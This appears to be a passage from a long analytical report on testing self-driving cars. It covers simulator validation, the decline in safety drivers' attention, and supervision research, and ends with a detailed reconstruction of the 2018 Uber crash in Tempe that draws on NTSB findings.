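Simulators seem better at ranking versions of the software than at predicting how often each one will fail. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics and car company, compared six versions of its driving software in a world model and in real cars. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports the same order in both, with correlations of −0.88 for dangerous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. The minus signs presumably mean that one measure goes up when the other goes down. With only six versions, the true strength of the second correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to almost 1.

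*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) moved driving software from a simulator to a full-size car. It first compared three methods in simulation using a noisier view of the road, estimated from a single camera. The method that had been best before was still best, but it completed only 8 of 30 simulated drives. The methods ranked in the same order on the real car. A developer could reasonably use such results to choose between two versions, but not to decide that the better one is safe enough for the road.

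Waabi, a company developing self-driving trucks, recreates individual real drives in its simulator, runs the same software in both and measures how far apart the two paths are. The score is 100 percent minus the average relative distance between them. In *Simulator realism*, Waabi's founder, Urtasun (2025), reports a score of 99.7 percent and calls this "irrefutable evidence" of a faithful simulator.

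Urtasun is right that paired drives are a stricter check than overall statistics. A simulated truck might brake hard as often as the real one but for different reasons, such as nonexistent pedestrians instead of scraps of tyre. The same objection applies to Michigan's matching crash rates. However, the drives Waabi shows are lane changes and merges, and their scores of 99.0 to 99.8 percent are averages over tens of seconds. Such an average can hide a half-second delay in braking, which could turn a near miss into a death.

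Developers can also use simulation to learn more from each road test. *Sim2Val* runs some events both in reality and in simulation, measures how closely the results agree, and then uses many more simulated events to make the real-world estimate more precise. If the simulation explains a share ρ² of the variation in the real results, it can reduce the number of real events needed by up to that share. In a trial on a benchmark of recorded drives, ρ² was 0.57 at intersections, which would reduce the real events needed by up to 57%. For a real test car, *Sim2Val* found high correlations between simulated and real results on measures such as how well the car kept to the centre of its lane.

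A simulator's predictions about lane-keeping and lane changes are easy to check because both happen all the time. Crashes are rare, so it takes a lot of real driving to find out whether a simulator predicts them correctly. Checking a predicted death rate would take as many real deaths as measuring the rate directly. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for public sets of paired simulated and real tests, to count how often a car passes in simulation but fails in reality, and the reverse.

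Software that learns to drive inside a simulator needs especially careful checking. Xiaomi's simulator-trained model collided in 0.4 percent of 1,000 simulated test scenes, compared with 1.2 percent for the best earlier model. The test scenes were new, but they ran in the same simulator the model had trained in, so some of the improvement may come from learning the simulator's quirks.

### How much testing could move off the road

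Michael DeKort, an engineer who campaigns against testing on public roads, argued in a comment on the *Brad Ideas* post that simulation should do at least 99.99 percent of the work. He said that learning on the road how to handle crashes would mean repeating thousands of dangerous situations thousands of times each. SAE's *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!* (2019) makes a similar case, using "shadow driving" to mean testing with a safety driver, not shadow mode. Waabi has gone further, claiming that its simulator can prove its trucks safe without running them for miles on real roads, according to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*. Waabi still uses road testing for final validation, and Tech Brew (2025) reported that Waabi's trucks were driving on public roads in Texas with safety drivers.

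Goedicke and colleagues call road testing "irreplaceable" because it exposes cars to surprises like a woman chasing a duck. World models have weakened this argument, since an engineer can now generate such a scene in minutes. But someone still has to think of the scene, and they can't learn from the simulator how often similar events happen on real roads.

Real traffic can supply both without a car that drives itself. A person can drive a car fitted with the sensors, or a drone can film a junction. Knauss and colleagues found that carmakers in 2015 and 2016 already used public roads mainly to collect data for simulation. Collecting data with a human driver or a drone exposes bystanders to little more risk than ordinary traffic does, so the need for real-world data does not by itself justify letting unfinished software drive among them.

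Developers can't learn from human-driven cars how people will behave around a car that drives itself, or whether the complete system will act on the road as it did in the simulator. They have to test that with the software in control. *Brad Ideas* adds that nobody would trust a car without a good record on real roads. But developers don't have to begin road tests with software that hits most pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing. The Michigan team found that fault without endangering anyone.

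The two sides are partly discussing different uses of simulation. Developers can do most of their fault-finding in simulation, but simulation is much less able to prove how few faults remain. If a developer applied the 99.99 percent rule to distance, it would drive about 100,000 real miles for a billion simulated ones. That is only twice California's minimum for a testing phase, and even without a crash it is far too few miles to show that the car crashes no more often than human drivers do. The rest of the case for the car's safety would depend on the simulator being accurate.

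## How well people supervise a car that drives itself

During road tests, the safety driver has to catch any faults the developer missed in simulation and on the test track. Most of the job is watching the car drive correctly, sometimes for hours.

Two problems affect people who supervise a self-driving car. The first is the vigilance decrement, a decline over time in a person's ability to notice rare events while monitoring. It can occur within a single drive, even in an unfamiliar car. The second is automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less because it has usually worked. It develops as they get used to a car that drives well, so it can affect someone who is wide awake.

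### Why a better car can be harder to supervise

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the car and its safety driver as one combined system. They calculate how often the system as a whole fails:

unhandled failures per mile = the car's failures per mile × the chance that the safety driver misses a failure

A safety driver "misses" a failure by reacting too late, or by reacting in time but doing the wrong thing, such as swerving into another car. If 1 percent of reactions come too late and 1 percent of the rest are wrong, the safety driver misses about 1 failure in 50.

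If the chance of a miss stayed the same, every improvement to the car would make the test safer. Koopman and Osyk argue that it rises as failures become rarer. They describe five stages:

1. The car fails constantly, for example by trying to leave the road every few seconds. The safety driver should end the test, and the car does not belong on a public road.
2. The car fails fairly often. The safety driver expects another failure within seconds or minutes and stays alert. The main risks are a wrong reaction and, eventually, fatigue.
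3. The car fails infrequently. The safety driver's attention drifts, although failures are still common enough to be dangerous.
4. The car fails very rarely and detects most of its own failures. Even a fairly inattentive person can cope if the warning comes early enough.
5. The car practically never fails. The safety driver is there in case that belief turns out to be wrong.

Koopman and Osyk expect the greatest danger when failures are infrequent. The invented figures in this table show how that could happen.

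| The car fails once every | The safety driver misses | An unhandled failure occurs once every |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 1 failure in 10,000 | 10 million miles |
| 20,000 miles | 1 failure in 50 | 1 million miles |
| 10 million miles | 1 failure in 2 | 20 million miles |

Between the first row and the second, the car becomes 20 times better but the safety driver becomes 200 times worse, so unhandled failures are ten times as common. If all of California's test cars were like the one in the second row, they would have about nine unhandled failures a year at their recent mileage, compared with about one a year if they were like the one in the first. In the last row, the safety driver misses half the car's failures, but the car fails so rarely that this hardly matters.

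One unhandled failure per million miles is less frequent than police-reported crashes, which the average human-driven vehicle has about every 300,000 miles. But the danger depends on how severe the failures are. If 1 in 100 killed someone, they would cause a death every 100 million miles, close to the human rate of one per 84 million. If 1 in 10 did, the death rate would be about eight times the human rate. These figures don't include crashes that other drivers cause.

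The early car is safer in this example only because its safety driver is assumed to catch 9,999 out of 10,000 failures. At an average of 25 miles per hour, a car that fails every 1,000 miles fails about once in 40 hours of driving, or a working week. It is hard to believe that anyone would be that reliable when failures come a week apart. If the safety driver missed more than 1 in 1,000, the early car would be more dangerous than the one in the middle row. Koopman and Osyk's curves are also hypothetical, so they show that a car can become more dangerous to test as it improves, but not whether this always happens or at what failure rate.

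Koopman and Osyk's practical advice doesn't depend on the exact figures. They warn that a developer should usually tighten supervision as the car gets better, rather than relax it, until the car is nearly as safe by itself as a human driver. They also want the developer's safety case to show that a person can handle the kinds of failures the car has. Someone has time to correct a car that drifts slowly out of its lane, but perhaps not one that suddenly swerves.

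### How attention declines in ordinary drivers

Most experiments on supervision use ordinary drivers in Level 2 cars. Their task is close to a safety driver's, but they have little or no training.

Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2023), in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, had people drive a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan on real roads, with and without partial automation. The drivers also did a detection task, responding as quickly as possible whenever a signal appeared. Their performance got worse over eight consecutive periods, and did so faster with the automation on. The comparison matters because people also lose concentration when driving manually.

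Responses were slowest in the Volvo. Biondi and colleagues attribute the differences between cars to their displays and controls, which suggests that a developer's design choices can make supervision easier or harder. However, a slow response to a test signal is only indirect evidence that someone would miss a real failure.

Monotony is part of the problem because it makes people sleepy, even if they slept well. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) used the monotony of automated driving, rather than sleep deprivation, to tire 20 participants in a Ford simulator. Based on three earlier studies, the team expected signs of fatigue after as little as 15 minutes. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) used recordings of brain activity to study the same problem on a test track.

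Evidence from everyday driving is less clear. Researchers at the University of Utah lent 30 people a Level 2 car for six to eight weeks and filmed them on their motorway commutes. On one randomly chosen day a week, the drivers had to leave the automation off. The researchers then reviewed 297 hours of video, with tape over the part of the screen that showed whether the automation was on, to avoid biasing their judgment.

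The drivers showed more signs of fatigue with the automation on than when they had chosen to drive manually. But they seemed just as tired on days when they weren't allowed to use it. This may be because people switch the automation on when the road is easy and dull, and such roads tire them either way. The drivers did use it less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks. Without the compulsory manual days, the automation would have looked responsible for all the extra fatigue.

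The Utah study found stronger evidence that people become less careful with experience. The cars warned drivers who took their hands off the wheel or, in the Cadillac, their eyes off the road, and these warnings became more frequent over the weeks. The drivers also used their phones more, but they did so whether or not the automation was on, so they may simply have become more relaxed in a borrowed car. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* reports that drivers said in surveys that they felt more comfortable not monitoring the automation closely as they gained experience. How much they trusted the automation did not seem to affect their attention. If that is right, a developer can't use safety drivers' stated trust in the car to predict which of them will become complacent.

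Some drivers take their hands off the wheel almost immediately. In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues analysed video of 12 people who each drove a Tesla on English roads for about 40 minutes. The team told the drivers they were responsible for the car at all times. The Tesla showed a message if the driver's hands were off the wheel for 60 seconds, and 11 of the 12 received at least one. Drivers did not respond to seven of the 20 messages for another 15 seconds, until the car sounded a tone.

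One of these drivers was alert and looking at the road, but did not see the message and was confused by the tone. A safety driver in the passenger seat had to explain what to do. On five occasions, drivers were wrong about whether the automation was on. One wanted to see whether the Tesla would take an exit by itself, and kept both hands near the wheel in case it went wrong. A slight touch had already switched the automation off, so for a moment nobody was steering. These 12 people were new to the car, and a trained safety driver should make such mistakes less often. But a safety driver also has to keep track of the car's mode, and looking at the display takes attention away from traffic.

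### Seeing a hazard and still not acting

A person supervising a self-driving car can watch the road and still fail to take over. In test-track experiments that Victor and colleagues published in 2018, 76 people supervised a car that drove itself reliably for about half an hour. Then a stationary car or a bag appeared in the lane, and the test car did not avoid it. Twenty-one people (28 percent) crashed while looking at the object. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented the crashes. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had expected the car to avoid the object.

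If safety drivers performed this badly, the middle car in the table would have an unhandled failure about every 72,000 miles instead of every million. That figure is only an illustration, because the participants were not professionals and 76 people are too few for a precise estimate. But a miss rate of 28 percent among people who were looking straight at the hazard makes it hard to assume that safety drivers would have a very low one.

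People do much better when the car asks them to take over. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), a study by Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo, tested 17 Volvo employees on a track near Gothenburg. The participants played a game on a tablet while the car seemed to drive itself, though someone was actually driving it from the back seat. After 4.5 or 14 minutes, the car sounded a tone, tightened the seat belt and displayed a message that the automation was ending. A few seconds later, the car in front changed lanes, revealing traffic cones that the participant had to steer through.

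All 17 participants took over well before the cones, and none crashed. They began to steer at least as early as when they had driven the whole way themselves, and the longer spell of automation did not delay their steering. They did go slightly faster and accelerate a little harder. In driving simulators, by contrast, researchers had found that people reacted later and manoeuvred more roughly after automated driving, and that longer spells often made both problems worse.

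Pipkorn and colleagues could not tell whether people did better than in simulator studies because the car was real or because the task was easier. Their participants had 9 to 11 seconds before they reached the first cone, were travelling at about 70 kilometres per hour and had already practised the manoeuvre. In a typical simulator study, drivers encounter a broken-down vehicle at more than 100 kilometres per hour. Seventeen participants without a crash are also too few to rule out a high risk, because the result is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a crash rate of up to about one in six.

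The difference between the two track studies matters more for safety drivers. Participants in Pipkorn and colleagues' study did not have to supervise the car, because it alerted them when they needed to take over. A test car can give such an alert only if it detects its own failure. If the software doesn't recognise a pedestrian, it gives no warning, and the safety driver is in the same position as the people who hit the stationary car or the bag.

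Published takeover times are optimistic when applied to safety drivers. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a review of 129 studies in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to switch off the automation after a request, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels about 55 metres in 2.72 seconds. A safety driver whose hands are already near the wheel may be quicker than someone playing a game, but must first notice that something is wrong, and the review's times leave out that step because they start when the car alerts the driver.

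### Professional safety drivers

Professional safety drivers are trained and paid to supervise the car, but they do it for whole shifts, month after month, which gives complacency far more time to develop than an experiment does. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, states without qualification that research has shown humans to be poor safety drivers, though far less research covers people who do the job for a living.

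The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, 2025), a study of all eight people who supervised a bus service of three automated shuttles in Linköping, Sweden. The shuttles ran at about 13 kilometres per hour on a 3.7-kilometre route through a university campus and a suburb. The operators were experienced bus drivers with four days of extra training, and most had supervised shuttles for more than a year.

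In the first part of the study, the operators wore eye-tracking glasses during the first and last hours of an afternoon shift. The researchers had marked places along the route where a safe operator needs to look in particular directions, such as both ways before a junction. The operators failed to look left in 21 percent of the cases where they should have, right in 38 percent and behind in 58 percent. They seldom failed to look ahead. At one bus stop, they spent about 10 percent of the time looking at their phones, which they used for some work tasks.

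Lack of sleep does not seem to explain this. In the second part of the study, the researchers followed the operators for two months in 2023. The operators had slept less than six hours before 27 percent of shifts, but they reported being sleepy at the start or end of only about 1 percent of shifts. Ahlström and colleagues suggest that the operators may have relied too much on the shuttle, been unable to stay attentive for long periods, or both.

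The figures are an imperfect measure of what operators noticed, because someone can notice a cyclist out of the corner of an eye or look straight at one without taking it in. The researchers did not measure how often the same people skip these glances when they drive an ordinary bus, so the study can't show how much of the neglect was due to automation. No incident occurred during the eye-tracking, but there were reports of shuttles running red lights and hitting obstacles at other times, which suggests that operators do not always step in.

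The operators also spent time watching a display of what the shuttle had detected, because it helped them anticipate sudden braking that could throw a passenger to the floor. But the display doesn't help with the most dangerous failures, since a pedestrian the sensors miss won't appear on it.

Ahlström and colleagues call their results a best case. The employer had picked healthy, dedicated drivers, who spent only about 60 percent of their working days on the shuttles and could take short breaks when needed. A slow shuttle also gives its operator more time to react than a car at city speed does. But these early shuttles often braked unnecessarily, which may have kept the operators more alert than a smoother robotaxi would.

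The phone use at the bus stop suggests that the operators looked away where they thought little could go wrong. Drivers in the Utah study made a similar judgment, using the automation less in difficult conditions. This habit does little harm if the car mostly fails in places that look difficult, but it is dangerous if the car fails on a quiet road, as in Tempe, where the Uber operator had repeatedly been looking down. The average chance of a miss in Koopman and Osyk's formula can therefore be misleading, because the risk depends on whether failures happen while the safety driver is paying attention.

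Better data on trucks may be coming. The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, or FMCSA (2025), has hired the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to collect data on workload, fatigue, alertness and distraction among people who work with automated trucks, including those who monitor them remotely. The study will use a literature review, interviews and a simulator, so it will not show how safety drivers behave on a real road after months in the job.

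### Breaks, training and monitoring

*Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (2022) is the fullest public account of how a developer tries to keep its safety drivers attentive. Waymo combines education about fatigue, regular surveys in which safety drivers rate their own alertness, monitoring inside the car, small tasks to keep drivers engaged, and flexible schedules. A tired safety driver can take a break or do other work that day. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022) describes these measures in detail but gives no figures for how many more mistakes safety drivers catch because of them.

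In the Linköping study, sleepiness rose by about one point on a nine-point scale during each hour of supervision. The operators, who had a break between the two sessions, did not rate themselves significantly sleepier in the last hour of the shift than in the first, although their blinks were slightly longer, a sign of fatigue. This suggests that frequent breaks may matter more than shift length, at least for people with reasonable schedules. A limit of eight or ten hours does little to prevent drowsiness if boredom can cause it in 15 minutes. Long shifts combined with short nights are still a risk, and FMCSA says its data may help it assess requests to relax the limits on truck drivers' hours.

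**Training.** Safety drivers need to practise taking over, because a wrong reaction can be as dangerous as none. Training can also prevent the confusion about modes that Banks and colleagues saw. It is less clear that training keeps people attentive. The shuttle operators had professional licences and special training and still missed many glances, and instructions did not prevent the crashes in the 2018 track experiments. Koopman and Osyk recommend repeated training as failures become rarer, because safety drivers who rarely have to intervene get little practice on the road.

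**Monitoring the safety driver.** A camera can detect when a safety driver closes their eyes or takes a long look at a phone. In Waymo's programme, the car can then sound a tone, vibrate the seat, flash a light and send live video to a colleague elsewhere. Francesca Favaro, who led Waymo's research on safety practices, told Axios (*Smart cars' biggest safety risk?*, 2022) that such cameras can help but are not enough alone.

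A car's driver-attention alarm sounds only after the driver has stopped paying attention. Electrek (2025) reported a passenger's account that the safety driver fell asleep at least three times during a Tesla robotaxi ride in San Francisco. The car's alarm woke the driver each time, but nobody was supervising the car until it sounded. One passenger's account is not enough to establish how common this is.

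People also learn how an alarm system behaves. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) followed 14 drivers new to partial automation as they used a Tesla for a month. The drivers learned that if they ignored its attention reminders for too long, the car would slow down and lock them out of the automation. Someone who knows how long the car takes to respond can look away for just under that time. An employer who reviews video of the driver can discourage this, but the maker of a private car usually can't.

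A camera also can't tell whether someone who is looking at a hazard understands that the car won't stop for it. The drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' study would have passed a gaze check right up to the crash.

During monotonous stretches, Waymo gives its safety drivers short interactive tasks. Judging by CleanTechnica's description, the tasks seem to be questions about things like the weather or the road, which the driver answers with a button on the steering wheel. Research on ordinary drivers suggests that an extra task can ward off fatigue, but a complicated one can make a person slower to take back control. Questions about the road are probably the safest choice, because the driver has to look at it to answer.

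### A second person in the car

A second person can watch the software's display and take notes, so the driver can keep looking at the road. The second person can also spot a hazard or notice that the driver is falling asleep. In Banks and colleagues' study, the person in the passenger seat got the confused driver's hands back on the wheel.

Suppose each of two supervisors misses 1 failure in 50. If their misses are independent, both miss the same failure only once in 2,500. For the middle car in the table, that would reduce unhandled failures from one per million miles to one per 50 million. But their misses are unlikely to be independent, because both may trust the same car, be tired at the end of the same shift, or be distracted by the same conversation. If the second person misses 1 in 4 of the failures that the first misses, both miss 1 failure in 200, and there is one unhandled failure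 per 4 million miles.

Even that calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the second person can act in time. Someone without a brake pedal has to see the hazard and warn the driver, who then has to react, and in many emergencies this takes too long. A second person is probably more useful for keeping the driver attentive than for catching a failure at the last moment. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars before the Tempe crash. Koopman and Osyk argue that supervision may need to become stricter at that stage of testing.

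### Measuring how many failures people miss

A developer could settle many of these questions by measuring how often its own safety drivers miss a failure, but measuring a rare event takes a lot of driving, as Kalra and Paddock found with deaths. For the middle car in the table to be as safe to test as the early one, its safety driver could miss no more than 1 failure in 500. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 divided by the miss rate, or 1,500 failures without a miss. A car that fails once every 20,000 miles would have to drive 30 million miles to produce that many, more than three years of all the test driving in California.

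Staging failures on a closed track is faster and endangers no bystanders. But each safety driver's first staged failure is the most informative, because afterward the driver will be expecting another. A company would therefore need hundreds of drivers, or long uneventful gaps between failures, to estimate a low miss rate. A much smaller trial could still reveal a serious problem. If safety drivers missed 28 percent of failures, a trial with ten drivers would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one miss.

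## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first person killed in a crash with a self-driving test car. Uber's software was driving, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. The car recorded its sensor data and filmed Vasquez throughout the trip, so the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could reconstruct what the software calculated and where Vasquez was looking.

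The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the speed limit was 45 mph. Herzberg was crossing from the median, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven the loop about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had supervised 73 of those laps.

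### The last six seconds

Uber's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was 107 metres away. The table shows how the software interpreted her from then on.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
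| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

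The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then delayed braking for a second. An alarm sounded with 0.2 seconds left. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after. The car had lost about 5 mph before the impact, mainly because it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction.

### Why the software never predicted that she would cross

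The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane. But whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. A single position shows neither speed nor direction, so the software usually predicted that the object would stay still.

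If the classification then lasted a few tenths of a second, the software had a short history and could assign a goal. It did this 3.9 seconds and again 2.5 seconds before impact, and both times predicted that Herzberg would travel along the left lane, when she was actually walking across it. Each time, the next change of classification erased the history again.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical supplement to the main investigation, describes a second fault. The software did not assign pedestrians a goal of crossing unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. The usual explanation, that Uber had not programmed the car for jaywalkers, therefore covers only one of the two faults. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it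 would probably have detected her sideways movement even while it classified her as a bicycle.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software detected that she was partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her to the right. It again treated her as stationary, but she was walking from left to right, into the car's planned path, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks, but it had not prepared its software to predict that they would. Its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber had trained them on a closed track with motorised dummies that moved out in front of the car.

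### How much room the car had to stop

The car had more than enough room to stop when it first detected Herzberg. At speed v and constant deceleration a, a car stops in a distance of v²/2a. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and 44.3 mph is 19.8 m/s:

19.8² / (2 × 7) ≈ 28 m

Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. In that time, it would travel

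19.8 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) / 6 ≈ 25.4 m

and slow to 14.9 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes another 15.9 metres, which brings the total to about 41 metres. The car had 107 metres, so it could have kept going for more than three seconds after the first detection and still stopped within Uber's limits. The last moment to start braking was about 2.2 seconds before the impact, when the software still predicted that a "bicycle" would travel along the next lane.

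When the software finally recognised the emergency, the car was only about 22 metres from Herzberg.

### Why the car held back its brakes

Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency if the car would have to exceed either braking limit to avoid a collision. It then suppressed braking for one second, during which it could check that the hazard was real and look for another path, or the safety driver could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car swerve or brake violently.

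This concern was reasonable because a car that brakes suddenly can be hit from behind. Rear-end collisions made up 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving cars, although the NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of them. NTSB investigators accepted that a short delay might make technical sense in an unfinished system. But the software did not alert Vasquez when the delay began, even though Uber relied on her to act during it.

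After one second, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gently, rather than brake hard to make the crash less severe.

The collision was unavoidable under the limits Uber had set, but harder braking might have prevented it. Police measured an average deceleration of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², in braking tests on that road. At that rate, the car could have stopped in about 21 metres, slightly less than the distance it had left. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit the pedestrian, but at a much lower speed.

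Rough estimates from the recorded speeds suggest that removing the one-second delay alone would have prevented much less harm than correctly predicting Herzberg's path a second earlier. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact but kept its limit on how fast braking could build, it would still have hit her at a little over 30 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

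### What the safety driver was doing

Vasquez spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the first lap. In the last three minutes before the impact, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those looks lasted at least 3 seconds. Her last look down began just before the sensors detected Herzberg and lasted from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before the impact.

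Records from a streaming service show that Vasquez's account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip, including the crash at 9:58. The NTSB concluded that she had placed her personal phone at the bottom of the console and that it was distracting her.

Vasquez has denied watching the show. She first told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which safety drivers recorded unusual events, but its log showed no activity at that time. *Demand For Dismissal* (Kratter and Morrison, 2022), a letter in which her lawyers asked prosecutors to drop the case, says instead that she was only listening to the show, on a phone on the passenger seat, and was looking at work messages on a second phone near her right knee. According to the letter, Uber allowed safety drivers to listen to shows and expected them to monitor the messages.

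The streaming records show that the programme was playing, but not whether Vasquez was watching it. The case never went to trial, so no court decided between the two accounts. Which one is true affects Uber's share of the blame, because if the lawyers are right, the distraction was part of the job. The risk to Herzberg was the same under both accounts, since Vasquez was looking away from the road.

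An attentive driver could probably have stopped. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague who was dressed in dark clothes and holding a bicycle, and could see her from 194 metres. That test was fairly easy, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. The NTSB made a stricter assumption, that a driver coming out of the bend before the crash site might not notice Herzberg until 3.9 seconds before the impact, 74 metres away. It calculated that this driver would have had 1.9 seconds to start braking fully. That figure is slightly cautious, because at the measured braking rate the car needed only about 21 metres to stop, which would have left about 2.6 seconds.

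The NTSB concluded that an attentive safety driver would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But even an attentive driver might have failed to save Herzberg, because a safety driver must also decide that the car isn't going to brake by itself. If Vasquez had been watching and had waited for the software to brake until its last chance to stop within its own limits, she would have had about one second left to stop the car herself. In Victor and colleagues' track experiments, 28 percent of participants hit an object they were looking at.

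### The safeguards Uber had removed or neglected

Uber's test cars originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the recording simpler and that the change let it run more cars. The driver now occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Vasquez had started her training in the second role and switched to driving alone in October, about five months before the crash.

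Every car had a camera facing the driver, but Uber's supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 safety drivers who had broken the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The company therefore knew that some drivers broke the ban, but it reviewed too few recordings to know how common this was. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

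Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager. The ban on phone use was part of a larger booklet, and safety drivers did not sign it separately.

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without driver input when a collision is imminent. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Fortune (2019) reported an early finding that Uber had disabled it to reduce "erratic behavior". According to the NTSB's final report, however, it was disabled because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system might misread the other's signals, and because the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Uber did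 restrict braking because of false alarms, but the restriction it described to the NTSB was in its own software.

The engineering conflict was real, but Uber fixed it. By December 2018, the company had changed its radars' frequency, worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority, and begun testing with AEB switched on.

These decisions made each safeguard depend on Vasquez. The software suppressed braking because she was there to brake, and nothing fully replaced Volvo's system when it was off. With the second seat empty and the videos mostly unwatched, nobody was likely to notice if she stopped paying attention.

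### Two simulations of the crash

Volvo simulated how its own automatic emergency braking system would have responded, using 20 versions of Herzberg's movement with walking speeds and angles based on video of the crash. The simulated system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision in 17 versions, sometimes without stopping the car, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

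The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. It also assumed that the driver did not react, which makes the result pessimistic in one respect, because Volvo's system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before the impact and Vasquez might have looked up in time to brake.

The real system may not have done quite as well. Volvo designed its pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, about the speed the car was travelling. The NTSB reports that the function could reduce speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist, but slowing from 43 mph to less than 10 means losing more than 33 mph. The NTSB does not explain the difference.

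Physical tests support the general result. On a closed track, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same Volvo model at the crash speed towards a dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. In European safety tests, another Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided an adult pedestrian at speeds up to 37 mph.

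Uber ran its own simulation by feeding the sensor data from the crash into its September 2018 software. The company reported that the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, early enough to avoid hitting her.

The replay is good evidence that the original sensors had collected enough information to prevent the crash. It is weaker evidence about how well the new software would handle other pedestrians, because Uber wrote that software after the crash, knowing what it had to recognise. Uber also ran the replay itself. A fairer test would have used many recordings of people crossing, none of which the engineers had seen while changing the software.

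### The official conclusions

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone was distracting her. It also found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of safety drivers, and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three failures to a poor safety culture, meaning the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation deals with risk.

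The investigators also named Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. Tests found methamphetamine in her blood at a level that strongly suggested impairment, and state law required her to give way. The investigators could not establish whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to stop. The median had a brick path that looked like a walkway, next to signs telling people not to cross. Tempe replaced the path with rocks after the crash.

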